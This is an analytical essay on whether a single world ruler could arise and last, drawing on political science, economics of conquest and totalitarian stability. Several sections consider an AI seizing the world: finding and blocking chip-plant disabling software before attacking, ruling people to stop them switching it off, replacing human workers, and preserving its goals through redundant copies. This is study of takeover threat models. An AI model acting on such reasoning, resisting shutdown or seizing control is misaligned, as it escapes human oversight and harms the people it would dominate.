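### Wendt's argument from recognition

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. He restated the argument in a talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015), and guessed that it would take 100 or 200 years, though he said his argument did not depend on the number. He defines a world state as a collective authority over organised violence. This is close to domination without administration, because countries could keep their own armies, taxes and schools, but none could use force abroad without permission.

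In Wendt's first step, war between equals becomes too damaging. Countries depend more on trade with one another, and they copy one another's weapons, which grow more destructive until a major war would be suicidal.

In his second step, Wendt follows the philosopher Hegel in thinking that individuals and groups want others to recognise their identity, and will struggle until they get this recognition. Once they have it, they no longer need violence. He expects these struggles to produce a world of peaceful democracies.

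Such a world would not yet be a world state, because each country could still decide alone to attack another. Wendt therefore added a moral argument in 2015. Democracies hold that those in power should answer to the people they affect, yet foreigners have no say when a democracy decides to bomb them. He thinks this contradiction makes a world of separate democracies unstable and will eventually move it towards a world state.

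The moral step is the weakest part of the argument, because people can tolerate a contradiction between their principles and their institutions for a very long time. Recognition may also work against a world state, since a nation that has won it by becoming independent has a strong reason to stay independent.

Wendt counts the fall from 600,000 political units to fewer than 200 as evidence for his theory. He also counts the rise in the number of states since 1945, presumably because colonised peoples were winning recognition. If both a fall and a rise support the theory, changes in the number of states can't test it. He also cites the growing unity of the European Union, which Britain has since left.

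### More states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now. This overstates the increase in states, because some later members, such as Japan and Switzerland, had long been independent. But most of the new members came from the end of the European empires and later the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. According to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, another chapter by Taagepera and Nemčok, governments in Europe ruled 64% of the world's land in 1925 and rule 21% today, most of it in Siberia. Alesina and Spolaore's model would explain part of the change, since small countries are safer when there is less risk of war.

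The effective number of states is a better guide than UN membership because dozens of tiny new countries barely affect it. It also rose, from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995. But it repeatedly reached about 1,000 when empires broke up before 1600, so Taagepera can fairly treat the recent rise as a small reversal in a long decline. *Global State Formation* likewise argues that decolonisation has partly hidden the trend, since the leading power has become larger, from the Netherlands to Britain to the United States, though this comparison leaves out colonies. In *Beyond States and Empires*, Chabal, Feinman and Skalník (2004) dismiss the idea of a direct path to world government, which they attribute to Hart and Carneiro, as a "flight of fancy".

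Taagepera's figure for the British peak also overstates the empire's size, because it counts Canada and Australia as British until 1945, although both already had their own governments in 1920. Without them, the empire covered about 18 million square kilometres, less than Russia. The Mongol figure for 1309 similarly includes the lands of the family's western branches, which had stopped obeying the great khan decades earlier. If we leave out both cases, the record rose only from the Mongols' 20 million square kilometres in 1260 to Russia's 22.8 million in 1895, and no state has exceeded that since.

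### Area, population or number of states

Area is a poor measure of how hard a state is to govern. Taagepera notes that many record-breaking empires grew by claiming steppe, desert or tundra where few people lived. States have now claimed almost all such land outside Antarctica, so a state could set a new record only by taking territory from another state or merging with one. This is some reason to expect the largest states to grow more slowly.

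Population matters more for administration, and measured by population, there has been much less progress towards a world state. Nemčok and Taagepera report in *World population boom and stall* that the Han, Roman and Kushan empires together governed more than half of humanity around AD 100. The effective number of states by population was about 5 then and again in the nineteenth century, but had risen to 15 by 1995. What is now China held 37% of the world's people in 1800, while India, the most populous country today, has less than a fifth.

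The number of political units has fallen most sharply, but nearly all of the decline came from villages and small chiefdoms joining larger units, so the decline is weak evidence about whether China, India and the United States would ever merge.

None of the three measures distinguishes a ruler who merely dominates a territory from one who administers it. Taagepera knew that power mattered more than area, but thought that measuring the power of ancient empires would be guesswork.

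### Whether a trend can rule out a limit

An empire's size gives only a lower bound on how much land one state could govern at the time. If the British Empire really was one state, a single state can govern 27% of the world's land, at least loosely and for a few decades, but governing 60% might still be impossible.

The curves can't show whether a world state will form, because that outcome is built into them. An exponential curve keeps rising until it reaches the Earth's total land area. Taagepera's S-shaped curve has a ceiling, but he set it at that same area before fitting the rest of the curve. A ceiling of 40 million square kilometres would also be larger than every empire so far, but a curve with that ceiling would never reach the size of a world state.

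The largest states may also grow in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* suggests that states, like cities, may reach a size that they can't exceed until conditions change. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* traces the long-term trend to 24 separate jumps in empire size across five regions since the early Bronze Age. If growth comes in jumps, the date of a world state depends on the timing and size of the next change in conditions.

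Faster communication alone has not been enough to keep the largest state growing, since the largest state today is smaller than the Mongol Empire was. AI might remove other limits, such as the need for loyal human officials. If it did, the largest state could grow much faster than any of these curves predict, so a forecast of a world state in the year 4600 is no reason to think that an AI could not take over the world this century.

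## Whether conquest still pays

An agent that could take over the world might gain little by doing so. Most of the arguments about size concern the growing difficulty of ruling, but this one concerns the shrinking reward. A modern country's wealth lies largely in skills, credit and business connections, which an army can't carry off. If conquest destroys much of that wealth, profit would not be a reason to rule the world.

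### From Angell to the capitalist peace

The British journalist Norman Angell made this argument famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910). If a German army looted the Bank of England, he wrote, the panic would spread to Germany, because German banks and merchants depended on credit from London. Annexing territory would not make Germans richer either, since the farms and factories would still belong to the people who lived there. He also pointed out that the bonds of small states such as Belgium and Norway fetched better prices than those of Germany and Russia, so investors didn't seem to think wealth needed a large army to protect it.

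Angell had said that a war of conquest would be futile, not that it couldn't happen, so the outbreak of the First World War four years later doesn't refute him. His point about annexation is weaker, because it assumes the conqueror will leave private property alone.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke gave the argument a modern form in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). As countries develop, they rely less on land and minerals and more on knowledge and finance, which are harder to seize. Wages also rise, which makes the many soldiers needed for an occupation more expensive. Buying goods then becomes cheaper than stealing them. Gartzke found that development, open capital markets and similar foreign policies predicted peace between countries, and that democracy no longer predicted it once he allowed for these factors. But rich countries still fight, more often over other governments' policies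 than over territory.

### Skills, capital and supply chains

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) explains in more detail why an advanced economy would be hard to exploit even if its people didn't resist.

Skilled work is hard to supervise. A guard can see whether a labourer is digging, but not whether an engineer staring out of the window is idling or solving a problem. The conqueror therefore has to watch skilled workers more closely, which tends to reduce innovation. Moving the factories home doesn't help much, because many machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. Some of the most skilled people may also flee, although Brooks accepts that a conqueror who struck quickly and closed the borders could stop most of them.

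Capital can leave faster than people. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait's banks in 1990, they found that the money had already gone abroad electronically. Investors would also stop putting in new money, because no parliament or court could prevent a conqueror from confiscating their profits. Economies that depend on innovation suffer most, because new ideas need investors willing to take risks.

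A conqueror may also capture only part of a supply chain. If a car's engine comes from one country, its body from a second and its transmission from a third, whoever seizes the transmission factory has to buy or build the rest. Foreign carmakers would probably soon look for another supplier. Brooks's *Producing Security* (2005) argues that scholars of commerce and war have paid too much attention to trade and too little to where multinational companies produce things.

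Those companies also offer a substitute for conquest. By 1989, American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks concluded in 1999 that American willingness to conquer Canada was "zero". This was too confident, since in 2025 President Trump repeatedly called for Canada to become the 51st American state, though he spoke of using economic pressure rather than an army.

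Several of these obstacles would disappear if the conqueror took the whole world. Capital and skilled people would have nowhere else to go, and the ruler would control every part of every supply chain. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against conquering one country than against conquering all of them, though a conqueror who took countries one at a time would face these losses along the way. Skilled people would still be difficult to supervise after the whole world had been conquered.

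### What Germany took from France

The main evidence that conquest can pay comes from *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996), which examines the German occupations of the two world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concludes that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial society by crushing opposition and forcing people to collaborate.

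France during the Second World War is the most striking case. Germany charged the Vichy government "occupation costs" far above what the occupation actually cost, and spent the money on French goods. It also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its own currency by at least half, which made those goods cheap. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at about 37% of French output in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. Adjusted for inflation, the total for the whole occupation was 111% of France's 1939 output.

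These shares are somewhat too high because the output figures miss much of the black market. But the shares also leave out what the Germans seized. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* adds that Germany conscripted 649,000 French civilians to work in its factories, as well as thousands of prisoners of war, and took so much food that French adults had to live on about 1,500 calories a day.

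Occhino and colleagues cite the historian Alan Milward's estimate that Germany's income from all the countries it occupied equalled 40% of its domestic tax revenue. France supplied 42% of this income, an amount equal to about 17% of Germany's domestic tax revenue. On Liberman's figures, France provided about half of what Germany took from occupied Western Europe, and Germany exploited the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway at even higher rates. He suggests, as a conservative estimate, that a conquered industrial country is worth half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally of the same size. For example, if an ally would devote 40% of its output to the war, the conquered country would yield 20%.

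The French economy shrank under the occupation, as Angell might have expected, but Liberman blames a shortage of raw materials rather than resistance.

Liberman also argues that modern societies are easier to coerce than poor ones. Farmers can hide grain and feed themselves, but people in cities have to work or starve. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera suggested that an advanced economy needs computers, photocopiers and foreign travel, which a conqueror would have to ban because they also spread subversive ideas. Liberman replied that video cameras and computerised records help the police at least as much. China has combined censorship with an advanced technology industry, which suggests that he was right.

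Brooks has two good objections to Liberman's evidence. Liberman studied only countries that an invader had managed to defeat, and only those the invader then tried to exploit. These may have been the countries least inclined to resist, so the ease with which Germany exploited France doesn't show that it could have exploited Britain.

The other objection concerns Eastern Europe, Liberman's only case since 1945. By one estimate, the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, and about two-thirds of that was spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the region came to $17 billion a year. Liberman counts Eastern European armies as a benefit that outweighed the subsidies, but these armies might not have fought for Moscow.

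In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of Liberman's book, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in places such as Bosnia and Chechnya. These places are weaker counterexamples because Liberman's claim is about industrial societies with a lot for a conqueror to take.

Germany's profits lasted only four years, and the war that produced them destroyed the regime. Liberman deliberately leaves out the cost of winning the territory and the retaliation of other states, and he agrees that conquest usually doesn't pay when these are included. His evidence therefore concerns whether a conqueror can profit from territory it already holds. A world ruler would be in that position, because the fighting would be over and no other state would be left to retaliate.

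### Small seizures and the war in Ukraine

States still attempt conquest, though one might expect them to have given it up if it had stopped paying. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Dan Altman, 2020) found that attempts to take over whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and hoped that its owner wouldn't fight for it. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

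This fits the view that large populations are more trouble than they are worth, but it fits equally well with a fear of starting a major war. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* gives a similar mix of reasons why states have fought less over oil than over gold, spices, salt and iron. By 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight for, local people were more likely to resist foreign rule and other states were more likely to retaliate. The argument that modern wealth is hard to seize because people can leave or refuse to work doesn't apply to oil, so it can't explain this restraint.

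Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an exception to Altman's pattern, since Russia tried to take the capital. Some of what Russia captured lost much of its value in the process. The Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, one of the largest in Europe, was in ruins when its last defenders surrendered. Russia also captured the nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia, the largest in Europe, but by the end of that September none of its reactors supplied the grid. Millions of people left Ukraine. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, more than Ukraine's economic output in the year before the invasion.

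Russia also gained farmland, coal mines and a land route to Crimea, but these seem unlikely to repay the war's financial cost. Most of that cost came from the fighting and from sanctions, both of which Liberman leaves out. The war is good evidence that taking territory from a determined defender with rich allies is ruinous, but much weaker evidence about the profits of a ruler whom nobody could fight or sanction.

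### When machines do the work

With advanced AI, a conqueror might not need the labour of the conquered. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a human elite that controls AI and robots no longer depends on everyone else.

That would undo much of Brooks's argument. A conqueror with AI engineers doesn't need to persuade captured engineers to work, and if it can finance its own research, it doesn't need to reassure investors. Gartzke's point about wages would also be weaker if robots could patrol the streets. The assets still worth taking would be land, minerals, power stations, data centres and chip factories, none of which can leave.

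But people can destroy a factory or a ship to keep it out of an enemy's hands. When German troops tried to seize the French fleet at Toulon in November 1942, its crews sank more than 70 of their own ships. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few plants in Taiwan, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the chipmaker and the supplier of its chip-printing machines could disable those machines remotely if China invaded. The machines also need parts and servicing from companies in Europe, America and Japan, so whoever seized the plants alone would control only one part of the supply chain, as in Brooks's example of the car.

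Owners may hesitate to carry out such a threat. French sailors sank their warships, but French factories went on producing for Germany, since the workers and managers had to make a living. An AI might also find the software that disables the machines and block it before attacking. The threat works only while chip plants are hard to replace. Losing them might merely delay an AI that already had enough machines to build new ones.

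### A superintelligence that can tax, steal or trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first released in November 2025, Thompson (2026) asks when a superintelligence would take from people and when it would trade with them. He assumes that it places no value on human welfare, wants as much as possible of something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips, and will get it in whichever way uses the fewest resources. He then considers cases in which humans are progressively weaker.

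| Situation | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| People can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than the theft | Trades |
| People can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a little if patient, everything if impatient |
| One AI rules permanently and nobody can leave | Taxes people if patient, takes everything if impatient |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance if patient, ignores people if impatient |

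A world ruler would be in the third situation. Thompson's argument about it comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that a bandit who stays in one place does better to tax its inhabitants than to ruin them, because they will go on producing. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax. The discount factor δ is the value it places today on one unit that it will receive next year. The AI prefers to tax if:

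δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose taking everything yields 100 units this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 40 every year. The AI will tax if it values a unit next year at least two-thirds as much as a unit this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because software doesn't die of old age. He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and that it cares little about the future. He therefore warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more predatory.

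But long life doesn't guarantee patience. If the AI thinks it has a 40% chance of losing power each year, it can't value next year's tax at more than 60% of this year's, so in the example it would take everything now. Even an immortal AI would do the same if its economy grew so fast that it could use the zinc to build machines that doubled in number every year, since one unit today would then be worth two next year, making δ only one half.

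A very patient AI might be dangerous because it could replace the people, an option Thompson's model leaves out. Suppose it takes everything this year and spends it on machines that produce 50 units a year from next year. That beats a tax of 40 units a year whenever δ is above 0.8. In this version of the example, the AI robs people if it is impatient, replaces them if it is very patient, and taxes them only if it is in between.

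Thompson partly anticipates this. He says that even if the AI could make zinc better than people, it might leave the job to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. This is comparative advantage, under which a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. But workers need land for food and housing. If the land that supports a miner could instead power machines that dig up more zinc than the miner does, the AI would gain by taking the land.

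The fourth situation draws on the economist Peter Leeson's study of precolonial west central Africa. Travelling traders were strong enough to rob the villages they visited, so villagers kept little worth stealing and produced goods for sale only when traders had paid in advance. In Thompson's model, the AI pays in advance if trade, after discounting for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as leaving people alone. If trade would bring it 50 units and ignoring them 30, it pays when its discount factor is at least 0.6.

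This argument holds only if the AI can't force people to produce. Unlike the traders, who had to move on, Germany stayed in France, conscripted workers and controlled the food supply. Thompson considers slavery, and argues that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and productive. But they would still be slaves, and this would protect only those who produced more than they cost to keep.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, he says, but its activities might poison their air or water, and they might be able to pay it to stop. It is unclear what they could pay with, since by assumption they have nothing it wants. This is the model's most serious limit, because a superintelligence able to conquer the world might well become self-sufficient soon after.

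History offers some support for the worry that trade depends on the weaker side's strength. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that white settlers at first mostly bargained with Native Americans for land because fighting was costly. They argued that settlers turned to taking land after the United States acquired a standing army, which let them pass the cost of fighting on to other taxpayers.

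### Ruling at a loss

An agent could have the power to conquer even if conquest never made money. Angell, Brooks and Gartzke give reasons why a state might not want another country's territory, but those reasons don't show that a strong enough state would fail if it tried to take it.

An AI with modest wants would be less likely to attempt conquest, because it could buy what it wanted and avoid the risk of a war. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that even an AI with unlimited wants might hold back, because it would have to delegate the seizure of resources to other AIs that it couldn't control. Gans's argument would not apply to an AI whose helpers reliably shared its aims.

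But agents also conquer for reasons other than profit. When Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin cited the expansion of NATO and denied that Ukrainians were a separate people. If an AI ruled people mainly to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, it would hardly matter whether they could produce anything of value.

The Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe shows that a state can rule at a loss for a long time. If Brooks is right, the region was a growing drain on the Soviet economy. Soviet leaders still kept it for more than forty years, partly as a buffer against the West, and the expense was one of the main reasons they let it go.

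## Whether a ruler without rivals decays or lasts

The Soviet Union had to keep up with richer states while paying to hold Eastern Europe. An agent that ruled the whole world would have no rivals. It might last much longer than past empires because no other state could take its place, but it might also decay because nothing would force it to stay competent.

### Comparisons with software, firms and empires

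Hanson makes the case for decay in *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias. He observes that some systems keep improving. Life on Earth slowly accumulates innovations, and industries with many competing firms keep inventing. Others rot, losing flexibility until they die or something new replaces them. Most of his examples are of rot, though he doesn't say which kind of system a world government would be.

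Software is one example of a system that decays. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change is then more likely to break something else, so changes become more expensive and rarer. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but people eventually discard almost every large program and write a new one. A world government's rules could easily become tangled in the same way. But people discard a program only when they can replace it. Some banks still depend on programs from decades ago because replacing them is risky, and a badly decayed government could likewise stay in power for a long time.

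Legal codes also grow more complicated and harder to change. Hanson's example of a remedy is the emperor Justinian, who had Roman law simplified in the sixth century. This example somewhat weakens the comparison, since it was a ruler who repaired the system.

The research Hanson cites on firms gives his argument little support. It found that a firm's risk of dying doesn't depend on its age, which is evidence against rot. Older firms do grow more slowly, but a world ruler would have nowhere left on Earth to grow. Hanson also suggests that most species slowly rot because they adapt to stable surroundings, and that the few that are more flexible outlast them. A world ruler might likewise be unable to cope with something new, but there would be no other ruler to replace it.

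Hanson's comparison with concentrated industries is more useful because it covers what happens without rivals. Innovation falls greatly when very few firms dominate an industry, but a monopolist that has stopped innovating can stay profitable as long as nobody else can enter the market. Hanson also cites nuclear power, where strict and globally coordinated regulation raised costs and held the industry back, though a ruler who wanted to suppress a dangerous technology would count that as a success.

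Empires are the closest comparison, and Hanson has added a note on Scheffer and colleagues' finding that states become more fragile with age. But those states had neighbours and mortal rulers. Hanson also lists a totalitarian regime too entrenched to resist among the risks of global governance, so he doesn't assume that decay would bring down a world ruler.

### Why success might lead to decline

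Success usually makes further success easier. A state that conquers a province gets more taxes and soldiers for its next war. If nothing held it back, the first large state might have kept growing until it owned everything. Since it didn't, something must restrain states more strongly as they grow. Bad luck alone can't be the explanation, because large organisations survive it better than small ones.

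One possibility is that success makes it expensive to try anything new. Suppose a team of engineers could spend a year on an idea with a 5% chance of earning £100 million, which makes it worth £5 million on average. A start-up whose engineers would otherwise earn it £1 million should try the idea. A large company whose engineers could earn it £10 million by improving its existing product should not. The large company chooses sensibly each time, but eventually some start-up finds a product that replaces the company's.

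A world ruler would have the same reason to avoid experiments, but there might be no newcomer to benefit from its caution. Rome left most of the poor lands beyond the Rhine unconquered because they weren't worth the expense, and peoples from there later took its western provinces. A world ruler would leave no land outside its control, though it might overlook a group or a technology that seemed too unimportant to watch.

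Parasitism is another possible cause of decline. Large firms already suffer from rivalry among their own managers, and in a world government all competition would be internal. Hanson likewise expects politics to turn towards internal conflict as outside threats weaken.

Biologists' model of predators and prey suggests how parasites, such as officials who take bribes, might stop an organisation from growing. Members who cooperate are like the prey, because they produce the surplus that lets the organisation grow. The parasites are like the predators and live off that surplus. In a small organisation, people soon notice parasites and remove them. As the organisation grows, watching everyone gets harder and the parasites multiply, until they consume the whole surplus and growth stops.

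If parasites multiplied at once, the organisation would settle at the size where the surplus ran out. But they take time to spread, so it overshoots. Suppose an organisation would double every decade if it had no parasites, and that parasites consume the whole surplus once they have adjusted to a size of 1,000 members. A simplified version of the model is then:

next size = present size × (2 − S/1,000)

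Here *S* is the size to which the parasites have adjusted, which is the present size if there is no lag and the size a decade earlier if the lag is ten years. In the table, that earlier size is assumed to be 50 at the start.

| Decade | Members without a lag | Members with a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 344 | 371 |
| 4 | 815 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 966 | 1,451 |
| 6 | 999 | 1,321 |
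| 7 | 1,000 | 725 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 493 |

With the lag, the organisation grows well past 1,000 members because it still has only as many parasites as a smaller one would. It then loses two-thirds of its members in three decades.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how long the lag would be in a real government. But this is a more serious argument for decay than most of Hanson's comparisons, because it applies even to a ruler without rivals. If the calculation continues past the collapse, the organisation recovers to nearly 1,400 members within another four decades. A real state may not recover, because its neighbours can invade while it is weak. A world ruler would have only rebels to fear, so it might survive a decline that would have destroyed an empire. And if it governed through copies that kept the same aims as they worked, the copies would have no reason to become parasites.

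### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world dictatorship could be far more stable than past dictatorships. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he examines regimes that controlled the economy, the media and the army to try to remake human nature. The main ones didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent to such regimes or a lucky accident.

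Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their regimes were very secure while millions of their subjects were starving, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Caplan concludes that these systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, not because the systems had become unsustainable. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something like private farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

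Caplan thinks these leaders changed course mainly because freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Senior party members were the most likely to see this, because they had the most contact with foreigners. A regime could cut off that contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then miss new ideas and fall behind its rivals. The historian Stephen Kotkin described a similar dilemma in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that states modernise because rivals force them to, and that autocrats have to find a way to import tanks or AI without also importing property rights and the separation of powers.

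A world regime would escape this dilemma. Its leaders would have no better-run country to envy, and it could stagnate without falling behind. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. New technology could deal with the problem of succession, since brain scans or genetic tests might keep secret sceptics out of the party, and leaders who lived longer might seldom need replacing. He thinks better surveillance of the public would help the regime less, since the danger came from doubters at the top.

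Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall in that time, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. He admits these figures involve guesswork. In making them, he gives little weight to an AI takeover, because he thinks modern communications would stop anyone from keeping a breakthrough in AI to themselves long enough to dominate the world.

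Caplan's evidence comes from very few regimes, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as essentially one case. North Korea supports part of his argument, since it has passed power from father to son twice without liberalising, which shows that a closed regime can manage a succession. But it has also survived for decades since South Korea became much richer. This suggests that freer neighbours are less dangerous than Caplan thinks, at least to a country with a powerful ally and, more recently, nuclear weapons. If so, removing those neighbours would add less to a regime's lifespan than he expects.

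### Storing a ruler's goals

Caplan's regimes changed because a new leader wanted something different. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that AI could prevent such changes. An AI need not age, and people could copy it like other software. If its goals drifted, it might be possible to reset it to an earlier state. Hanson also accepts, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation from its dictates.

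To rule with the same goals for millions of years, an AI would first have to record them exactly. Human founders leave a written constitution, and later judges argue about what it means. An AI could store a complete copy of itself. If an unforeseen case came up, it could restart the copy and ask it what it wanted.

The record would then have to survive. Stored data picks up errors, but a computer can compare three copies and accept whatever two of them agree on. To guard against larger accidents, the ruler could keep copies in different places. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. Over a billion years, the chance of this ever happening is about one in 100 billion. The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. A flaw in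 software they all use, or a saboteur with access to all of them, could make the real risk far higher.

The stored goals would also have to control what the ruler does. If learning changed the ruler's aims, as it might change a copy's, error correction would preserve the changed version too. The ruler could occasionally restart the original to inspect its successor, but the original would have to learn a great deal about what had happened since it was stored before it could judge. Preserving the ruler's goals would be much easier if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file that learning didn't change, but today's neural networks don't work that way.

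Finally, the ruler would need AI systems to do the work of police and soldiers, so that it wouldn't depend on people who might change their minds.

Even a ruler that managed all this could fall if it met a stronger civilisation in space or suffered a natural disaster too large for any backup to survive. It might also change its own goals after hearing a good argument against them. It could prevent that by forbidding whole lines of thought, but new technology often raises philosophical questions, so the ban might slow its technical progress. A ruler without rivals could probably tolerate the delay, though.

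If someone can build an AI with stable goals, these precautions make it plausible that the goals would last for centuries. Claims about millions of years are much harder to assess, because even a very unlikely failure that nobody has thought of would have a long time to happen.

### Whether waste would bring the ruler down

Hanson's comparisons mostly show a loss of efficiency, meaning that a system gets less out of its resources. A ruler can lose a lot of efficiency without losing control. Suppose the world produces 1,000 units a year and the force that prevents rivals uses 10. If waste destroys nine-tenths of the output, the ruler still has 100 units, which is enough to maintain that force.

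A ruler can also abandon its original aims and keep control. The Chinese Communist Party dropped much of Mao's programme after he died and has stayed in power. A machine government's aims might drift until its founders would no longer recognise them. This might leave its subjects better or worse off, but they still couldn't overthrow it.

Waste threatens control when it spreads to the guards. Inspectors may start taking bribes, or stop checking places where they have never found anything. If nobody has attacked for a century, it is hard to know whether the defences still work. The ruler may also not hear bad news, or may ignore it. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report problems, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Yet Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the top priority of the Soviet economy. A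 world ruler that cared most about preventing rivals might keep its guards effective in the same way while everything else decayed, especially if it staged surprise attacks to test them.

Inefficiency therefore poses little danger to a ruler that nobody can replace. But the ruler has to keep preventing rivals from emerging, and if its guards become less effective, somebody may be able to replace it.

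### Keeping competition on purpose

A ruler could also try to avoid decay by creating some competition itself. Bostrom points out that a badly governed state can recover today in several ways: its people can emigrate, new technology can arrive from abroad, and better-run countries can inspire reform or invade. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies, and that a superintelligent one might increase diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which create many variants and keep the best.

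Competition of this kind need not threaten the ruler's goals. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, as when a government lets businesses compete for customers, from competition that nobody controls. Farming spread through uncontrolled competition. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed larger populations, which tended to win fights over land.

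If a ruler lets regions compete, one could come to dominate the others. Suppose the ruler divides the world into ten equal regions and lets each govern itself. If one region's economy grows 3% a year relative to the others, it will have about a third of world output after 50 years and more than two-thirds after a century. The ruler could prevent this by taxing the winner or by copying its methods everywhere. But heavy taxes would reduce the reward for finding better methods, and copying would make the regions more alike, so the ruler would have to keep starting new experiments.

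The ruler could also allow variation only where it poses no threat, such as in ways of growing wheat. Experiments in AI design might produce something cleverer than the ruler, but better AI may also be the most useful thing its experiments could find. The ruler could test new designs on isolated computers, but it would still have to decide whether to trust a mind that it might not fully understand.

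Contests between regions also can't correct a ruler who rewards the wrong thing, because the regions will only get better at producing it. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government was one reason past societies had so much competition, which helped their cultures adapt. More competent government could reduce that competition, and would then speed up decay or reverse it depending on its goals. He expects the resulting variety to be useful in the long run, because some places would choose well. Under a single ruler, no place would be independent enough to choose differently.

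The amount of diversity a ruler can safely allow depends on what keeps it in power. The regime Caplan describes relies on officials who have never seen a better way to live, so even one free and prosperous region could undermine it. An AI guarded by loyal machines could let people in every region live as they liked, as long as nobody built a rival.
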